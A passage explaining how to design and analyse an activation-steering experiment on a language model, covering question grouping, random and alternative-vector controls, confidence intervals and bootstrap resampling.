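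Each test question appears in three wordings, and the model answers each wording with five random seeds. This produces 1,500 answers and 60,000 decoding steps, but the sample size is still 100 questions. The researcher therefore averages the results for each question before calculating any interval. All wordings of a question must stay in the same group, or the test would include questions that had already influenced the choice of heads.

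The controls are 19 random vectors of the same length as the brevity vector, added at the same layer. If the brevity vector has no special effect, the chance that it lowers attention more than all 19 is 1 in 20. Random vectors alone are a weak control, since Shih and colleagues found that several related vectors worked as well as the intended one in Qwen. The researcher therefore also tests three vectors for other behaviours, such as formality. Including the brevity vector and the unsteered run, there are 24 conditions, or 36,000 passes over finished texts.

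Suppose attention decreases for 75 of the 100 questions and increases for the other 25, with an average decrease of 0.04 across all 100 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.028 to 0.052 for the average decrease, and 65 to 83 per cent for the proportion of questions with a decrease. The decrease of 0.08 on the helicopter question was therefore in the usual direction but twice the average size. Méloux and colleagues recommend bootstrap resampling, which here means repeatedly drawing 100 questions from the test set with replacement and recalculating the result each time. The draws should take whole questions, not single decoding steps.

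The researcher should publish the result for every question and wording, since an average fall of 0.04 could come from a large fall in one wording and none in the other two. To test a second model from another family, the researcher would need a new vector and a new choice of heads, but could use the same 100 test questions.
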